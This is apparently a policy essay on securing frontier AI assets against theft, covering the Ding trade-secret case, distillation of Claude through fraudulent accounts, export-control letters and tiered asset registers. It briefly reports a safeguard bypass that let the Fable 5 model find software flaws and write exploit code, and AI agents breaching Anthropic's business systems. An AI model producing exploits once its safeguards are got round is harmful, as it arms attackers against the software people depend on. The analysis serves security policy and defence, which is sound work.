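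The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake (7 per cent, according to the indictment). MiraclePlus denies investing and wants the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and promised "necessary measures", without naming any.

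Unless the appeals change the outcome, prosecutors have proved that an employee stole from Google while setting up a business in China, but not that he did it for the Chinese government.

### Which lists would have named Ding's files

A list containing only weights would have missed everything in the seven categories. China's draft would probably have included most of it. The CET list would have covered the chips, at least as a field, because the 2024 version had categories for semiconductors and for advanced computing, and the White House dropped neither in August 2026. It is less certain that the list would have covered the cluster software, because the same revision removed data centres and cloud services.

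The company register has a more surprising gap. Software that lets thousands of chips share a job could qualify as an algorithmic insight under RAND's definition, since it makes training and inference cheaper, but a chip's instruction set or a network card's design probably wouldn't. So a company whose register contained only RAND's categories would have missed four of the seven categories of stolen secrets, even though its list was much broader than one for weights alone.

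Google doesn't seem to have had this gap. According to the indictment, the company let only employees whose jobs related to the subject see the seven categories. It also logged file transfers, monitored some of them for leaks, and limited network access for staff travelling to China. But Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company's confidentiality labels made little sense.

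The jury must have accepted that Google took reasonable steps to keep the secrets, because the law requires this for a trade secret. But reasonable steps are a legal minimum and fall well short of what would stop an intelligence service. If the defence's figure of 160,000 people is right, vetting could not have been enough. Even if each person were 99.99 per cent certain to be honest, the chance that all of them were would be about one in nine million, by the same arithmetic as in Nevo's example.

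Ding's method also shows a weakness of labels. He copied the contents of files into new ones, so any labels on the originals might not have carried over. Google's systems logged the uploads, but 19 months passed between the first upload and the search that found them, a delay that a longer list wouldn't have shortened.

The case is also only weak evidence that short lists lead thieves to target other assets. Ding took documents close to his own work, so access explains his choice well enough. Nothing public suggests that he wanted Google's weights and settled for chip designs because the weights were harder to get.

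The usefulness of the files is also disputed. Prosecutors argued that they let Ding skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. His lawyer said he never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them, and Zhisuan has since closed. A state with its own chip industry could have done much more with the same 105 documents, which is a good reason to put infrastructure designs on a register even though this theft seems to have had no practical result.

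### Distillation

The dispute over distillation is about training a model on the answers of someone else's model without permission. Nobody claims that a file left a company's servers, and AI companies routinely train small models on the answers of their own big ones.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has since accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has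 threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions over intellectual property theft.

No court has tested these accusations. Anthropic produced the figures itself and competes with the companies it accuses. But it has the account records, and outsiders can't easily do the count themselves.

In response to the sanctions in the Ding case, China's commerce ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term basic research, investment and open cooperation. That claim is broad enough to answer allegations about distillation too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called distillation "fundamental to intelligence" and said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models, according to IIPLA's *Treasury Secretary Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms of Sanctions*. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, criticized the administration for threatening sanctions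 over stolen intellectual property while letting China buy powerful AI chips.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much distillation could explain. If each exchange gave the developer 1,000 tokens of useful text, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. That is about 0.05 per cent of a training set of 30 trillion tokens, far too little to matter in pretraining. It could matter a lot in post-training, where developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples, and a strong model's worked answers to hard problems are well suited to that purpose.

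The estimate also varies greatly by company. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would give it 150 million tokens, while MiniMax would have almost 90 times as many. Copying Claude therefore plausibly explains some of MiniMax's progress but is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's. The true numbers may be higher, because Anthropic could count only the accounts it caught, and developers can also query other companies' models. But a developer with excellent examples still needs a base model, chips and competent engineers, which supports Toner's caution that distillation isn't the only reason Chinese companies keep up.

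None of the four lists deals well with copying a model through its answers. The weights never leave the company, so a weights-only list doesn't apply. China's draft doesn't restrict foreign use through an app or API. The CET list includes foundation models as a field but puts no duty on the companies that make them. A company could add its model's answers to its register, especially the detailed reasoning behind them, but it can't keep secret something it sells to the public. It has to protect the answers in other ways, such as checking who its customers are and looking for groups of accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions.

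Distillation is the closest example of displacement in these cases, since a developer that can't get the weights can still buy the model's answers. But nobody has shown that MiniMax or the others tried to steal weights first. Distillation is cheap and carries little risk, so a rival would probably use it even if the weights were poorly guarded.

### Two incidents in October 2026

TechSpot reported that authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026. The engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng, and no public information links the case to a foreign government.

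If the accusation is true, whoever did it was probably after conversations, which can reveal a training method but not a weights file. Executives also talk about money, hiring and release dates, which would interest an investor or a competitor as much as a spy, so we can infer little about the motive from the choice of room.

In the other incident, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it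 had followed the standards of security research.

Neither company suggests that the messages contained training methods, but they could have, like the chat channel in RAND's invented example. If a register lists a training recipe but security covers only the servers that store the official copy, a copy in a chat would be unprotected.

No list of AI assets would include salary records, but a foreign intelligence service can use them to learn which employees a company values most and therefore whom to approach.

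### The cases against four lists

The table applies each list as written, as if it covered the company concerned. The last column shows whether the list omitted the asset or the owner failed to guard something it already knew was sensitive.

| What someone took or sought | Weights only | China's draft | CET list | Register of weights and insights | Gap or failure to guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
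| Google's chip, machine and network-card designs (theft proved, under appeal) | No | Probably | Yes, as a field | No, unless it adds hardware | Failure to guard |
| Google's software for running chip clusters (theft proved, under appeal) | No | Probably | Partly | Probably | Failure to guard |
| Claude's answers, through distillation (alleged) | No | No | Only as a field | No, unless it adds answers | Gap |
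| Talk in an OpenAI conference room (alleged) | No | If the talk was about listed technology | If the talk was about a listed field | If the talk was about listed insights | Failure to guard, if true |
| Anthropic's internal messages (Cathedral's account) | No | If they described listed technology | If they described a listed field | If they contained listed insights | Failure to guard |
| Anthropic's salary records (Cathedral's account) | No | No | No | No | Gap, and a failure to guard |

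The weights-only list covers nothing in the table, perhaps partly because protecting weights works. OpenAI and Anthropic put their strongest protection around weights, and in both October incidents the companies reported that the weights were untouched. The table includes only things people took, so it leaves out assets that were successfully protected. The column does show that a company whose weights are secure can still lose other things that a rival would want.

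The broader lists cover more of the assets in these cases, but broader wording would have changed little in practice. The CET list covers Google's chips, but that does not make them harder to steal. Ding copied files that Google had already restricted, if the prosecution's account is right. The weak points in the two October incidents were a meeting room and another company's software, and adding a training method to a list would not make either more secure.

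The last column matters because gaps and failures to guard have different remedies. If the owner never thought of an asset as sensitive, adding it to the list can prompt someone to restrict access. Another entry only adds paperwork when the owner had already restricted the asset and still lost it, and the money would be better spent on finding out why nobody looked at the logs. In this small sample, failures to guard are more common than gaps, so the cases support basic protection across the whole company at least as strongly as they support longer lists.

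### Thefts nobody has found

No government or company seems to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

The lack of a publicly known theft of weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. If companies detected half of all such thefts and announced every one they detected, the chance that the public would have heard of none out of three would be 0.5 cubed, or 12.5 per cent. Companies probably announce far fewer than they detect, since an announcement would alarm customers and reveal to the thief what the company knows. If the public hears of only one theft in ten, the chance rises to 73 per cent.

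Detection also depends on the asset, since a company is more likely to notice a huge file leaving its network than an employee leaving with an insight in their head. If the public hears of one in ten thefts of weights but only one in a hundred thefts of insights, equal numbers of known cases would mean ten times as many actual thefts of insights as of weights. Nobody knows the actual rates, so the table can't show which asset spies take most often.

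It probably over-represents careless thieves as well. Ding uploaded files under his own name, told investors about his experience at Google and appeared at an investor conference as the head of a rival company while Google still employed him. Google missed the uploads for more than a year and found them only after it heard about that appearance. An agent working for an intelligence service would have had no reason to attend the conference.

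## Closing gaps and keeping a list current

The public record of thefts is too sparse to show where a list is wrong, so the people who maintain the list have to assume it has errors and plan for easy corrections. They can change the list or rely on rules that cover unlisted assets.

### Tiers, and a rule for moving between them

A mistake on a list does less harm in a tiered register, where the assets outside the strict tier still have a common baseline of protection, such as vetted staff, encrypted laptops and access logs that someone actually reads. This is what an invented AI company's register might look like in December 2026:

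| Asset | Tier | Reason | Owner | Expiry or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the unreleased model, with late checkpoints | Strict | A rival state could run them at once | Head of training infrastructure | Expires 30 June 2027, or when a free model is as good |
| Unpublished method that halves training costs | Strict | It would help with every later model, especially where chips are scarce | Head of pretraining | Expires 31 March 2027, or when anyone publishes it |
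| Rules for filtering training data | Strict | They fit on a page and work for other models | Head of data | Expires 30 June 2027 |
| Records of failed experiments | Baseline | They are useful, but hundreds of people add to them daily | Head of research | Review 31 March 2027 |
| Network design of the chip cluster | Baseline | Suppliers designed most of it and sell it to others | Head of computing | Review 30 June 2027 |
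| Weights of a 2024 model | Baseline | Free models are now better | Head of product security | Review 31 December 2027 |

The failed experiments are the hardest to assign to a tier. A short summary could hold most of their value to a rival, so the company might move the summary to the strict tier and leave the raw records where they are.

The company also needs a rule for moving assets between tiers. Suppose an asset moves up when its owner thinks a theft would save a capable state at least three months and nobody outside the company has it. One person can move an asset up immediately, but moving it down before its expiry date takes two people, because the company can lift a restriction later but can't undo a leak. If nobody renews an entry by its expiry date, the asset drops to the baseline.

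Owners will be tempted to renew every entry, but a cap of, say, 12 strict entries forces them to argue about which asset matters least. The cap also keeps the reviews manageable. If each entry is reviewed twice a year, 12 entries need about one review every two weeks, while 500 would need four every working day.

Even with expiry dates, tiers can protect a valuable technique too late. By the time a company sees that a technique is valuable, it may already be in dozens of chats and notebooks, and moving it to the strict tier means finding all the copies. The company could instead keep every promising result in the strict tier for its first month, but that would slow research when colleagues most need to discuss the idea.

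### The letters about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can use catch-all controls to cover unlisted assets. Under one rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters need a licence for any item covered by US export law if they know it is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries. If BIS considers the risk of such use unacceptable, it can also require a licence by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately.

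The Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June the company had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

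Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived on the afternoon of 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

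The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, later found in its own tests that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could reproduce the exploit.

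Lutnick eased the order in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says the company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises.

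The argument for such letters is that they are fast. This one came three days after the models' release, whereas BIS took 14 months after asking for comments in 2018 to add its entry on satellite-image software. The letter also covered foreigners' use of a model over the internet, which neither the former American entry on weights nor China's draft did.

The complaints were mostly about secrecy. The National Law Review points out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. BIS had used the same kind of letter in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, and the public learned of it only from the company's filing to investors. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence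 he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would get the controls lifted. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and didn't need one.

The secrecy also meant that another developer with an equally capable model couldn't learn from the letter whether it would soon get a letter of its own. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has tools to restrict their models, which may make them more careful but doesn't tell them what would trigger a restriction.

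The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on the military-intelligence rule and on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. But the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* applies those controls to technologies that agencies have identified through a process that includes public comment. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), adds that BIS had long advised companies that remote use of software isn't an export, and that a worldwide requirement on these grounds had no precedent. A customer sued but dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on the legal basis.

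The letter did very little to protect against spies. It stopped foreign customers from using the models but added no protection to the weights on Anthropic's servers. For two weeks it also locked out foreign employees who, as Rozenshtein warned, might have been needed to fix the problem.

The U.S. Congress' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill from April, would limit the secrecy. A letter would lapse 60 days after BIS issued a licence under it, unless the government published the letter or a matching rule. But the 60 days would start only when BIS issued a licence, so a letter that led to no licences could stay secret indefinitely. A better option, suggested by Mayer Brown, is for BIS to publish its technical criteria in the temporary holding category it used for satellite-image software in 2020, where an entry lasts a year unless BIS extends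 it. A letter could then cover the first few weeks, while officials write the entry.

### Trade-secret law

Trade-secret law doesn't depend on a list. In the United States, it protects any information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Filtering rules, chip designs and records of failed experiments can all qualify without an official having to think of them in advance.

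However, trade secret law mostly takes effect after a theft. A court can order a thief to stop using a secret, but a laboratory in Beijing can ignore the order, and its engineers can't unlearn a technique. The law also allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so the owner has to prove improper copying. That is difficult when the secret is an idea that a good researcher might have had anyway.

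Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, compared with ten for ordinary trade-secret theft, but it requires proof of intent to benefit a foreign state. That proof was missing in Linwei Ding's case. An engineer who steals to start a company may help a foreign government a great deal without intending to.

Sanctions don't require a trial. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends considering them under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property, though they too come after the loss.

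A company's register can help in court as evidence that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. It could also hurt the company's case if the company guards twelve items and neglects the rest, because a defendant could argue that the company never treated the others as secret. This is another reason to have real baseline protection for items that aren't on the list.

### New entries for new routes

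A list may include an asset but omit a method that rivals use to get it. Distillation is the clearest case. On 22 October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry agree on a definition of distillation attacks. According to MeriTalk, they would also write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing these attacks. NIST would have 180 days after enactment to begin talking to companies and a year to publish the standards once they are written, but the bill sets no deadline for writing them. Even if the bill had become law the day it was introduced, the talks could have started as late as April 2027.

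The definition is the difficult part. An honest firm whose 1,000 employees each asked Claude one question a day would match DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with the model in 150 working days. A test based on volume would therefore catch honest customers. Testing for purpose instead requires evidence of what the buyer did with the answers.

Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would publicly name and punish foreign organisations that carry out such attacks. A House committee approved it 43–0 in April. The bill distinguishes these attacks from training that follows a model owner's terms of service. This distinction is workable, but it lets companies decide much of what is forbidden, since they write the terms. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation calls for a narrower definition and stronger standards of evidence to protect legitimate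 research.

Broad wording can leave people unsure what is banned, even if it seems a quicker way to cover new routes. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. Many companies thought Chinese firms could still rent time on chips abroad. In November 2026 BIS wrote an explicit rule against large rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS also took the position that the 2023 wording had already banned them.

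The new rule is better designed. It sets an exact limit on computing power, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also write to individual companies about risky deals. A separate part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on chip shipments, lets the Commerce Secretary add countries without rewriting the rule.

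### How a threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date even if nobody tries to get around it. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 / g^t FLOP after t years.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Eightfold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
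| Sixteenfold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, what took 10^26 FLOP in January 2025 would take a fifth of that by about mid-2026. Kimi K3, which used at most about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, fits this estimate. In July 2026 it became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, as The National Law Review reported. One coding leaderboard doesn't prove that K3 matched those models overall, but a spy might well have wanted it before its release.

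Limits on chips become outdated in the same way. The November rule lets a Chinese company rent about 750 H100s from a data centre. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, these chips would take nearly eleven years to perform 10^26 operations. After two years of threefold annual progress, they would take about 14 months to train a model of the same ability.

The rate itself may have risen in 2026. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss reflects more computing as well as better methods, so it can't be used directly in the formula. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is easier to use. If algorithmic progress sped up by the same factor, a threefold yearly gain would become 3^1.9, or about eightfold, and the second row of the table would apply.

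### Reviews, expiry dates and moving lines

A review date is the mildest remedy, but officials often miss it, and an old entry stays on the list when nobody reviews it. The Pentagon missed its targets for the Militarily Critical Technologies List for decades. The 2018 export law requires a report to Congress at least every 180 days, but the Commerce Department still delayed for a long time over emerging technologies.

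With automatic expiry, an entry is removed unless someone makes the case for keeping it. This suits the strict tier of a company register, because an asset that lapses by mistake still has baseline protection. It is riskier for a law with no other protection to fall back on. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed more than once, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its controls in force. Its 2018 replacement has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Expiry dates seem more useful for single entries than for whole laws, since officials can let one entry lapse and keep the rest.

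A relative threshold changes without being amended, but the drafter has to choose what it tracks. If the purpose is to preserve a lead over a rival, the threshold should rise as the best models improve. The computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold set at the level of the largest run would, two years later, cover models trained with as little as a twenty-fifth of the computing used for the leading model, and many of those wouldn't be worth stealing. A company could instead protect any secret model that beats the best freely available one by a set margin on the company's own tests.

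If the purpose is to keep a dangerous ability away from other states, the computing-power threshold should fall as methods improve, because developing the same ability will take less computing power. Testing for the ability directly avoids the need to keep lowering the threshold.

For runs still in training, officials could publish a new computing figure every six months and let the old one expire. Companies would know the exact number in advance. If the appropriate figure changes threefold a year, the published one would be off by a factor of at most about 1.7 before the next update.

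### Signs that a list is failing

Owners and officials can watch for several warning signs, although most have more than one possible cause.

| Sign | Likely problem | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Most losses involve unlisted assets | Too narrow | The unlisted assets are worth little |
| Rivals catch up although listed assets seem secure | Too narrow | They made the same discoveries, or nobody noticed a theft |
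| Officials keep sending private letters | Too narrow, or too slow to change | They prefer to work in secret |
| Almost every request for an exception succeeds | Too broad | The rule deters bad requests |
| Staff or exporters can't tell whether an entry applies | Too broad or too vague | They need better training |
| Nothing ever comes off | Too broad | The list is new |
| Applications pile up | Too broad | The office has too few staff |

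Some of these signs are visible in the United States. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months, according to Just Security. The Forum's members want protection from distillation, so his explanation for the narrowing deserves some caution. But if he is even partly right, they have lost much of their lead through distillation, which most lists don't cover.

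Members of both parties have also introduced a bill to address a backlog of licence reviews, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' announcement, *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog in Export License*, calls historic. As of July 2026, BIS had added no organisations to its list of restricted foreign organisations since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A list can become outdated because nothing is added as well as because nothing is removed, although diplomacy with China could also explain the pause.

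A company can test its register before any of these signs appear. It can hire a team to break in and take whatever a rival state would want most, without telling the team what is on the register, and then check how much of what the team took was listed.
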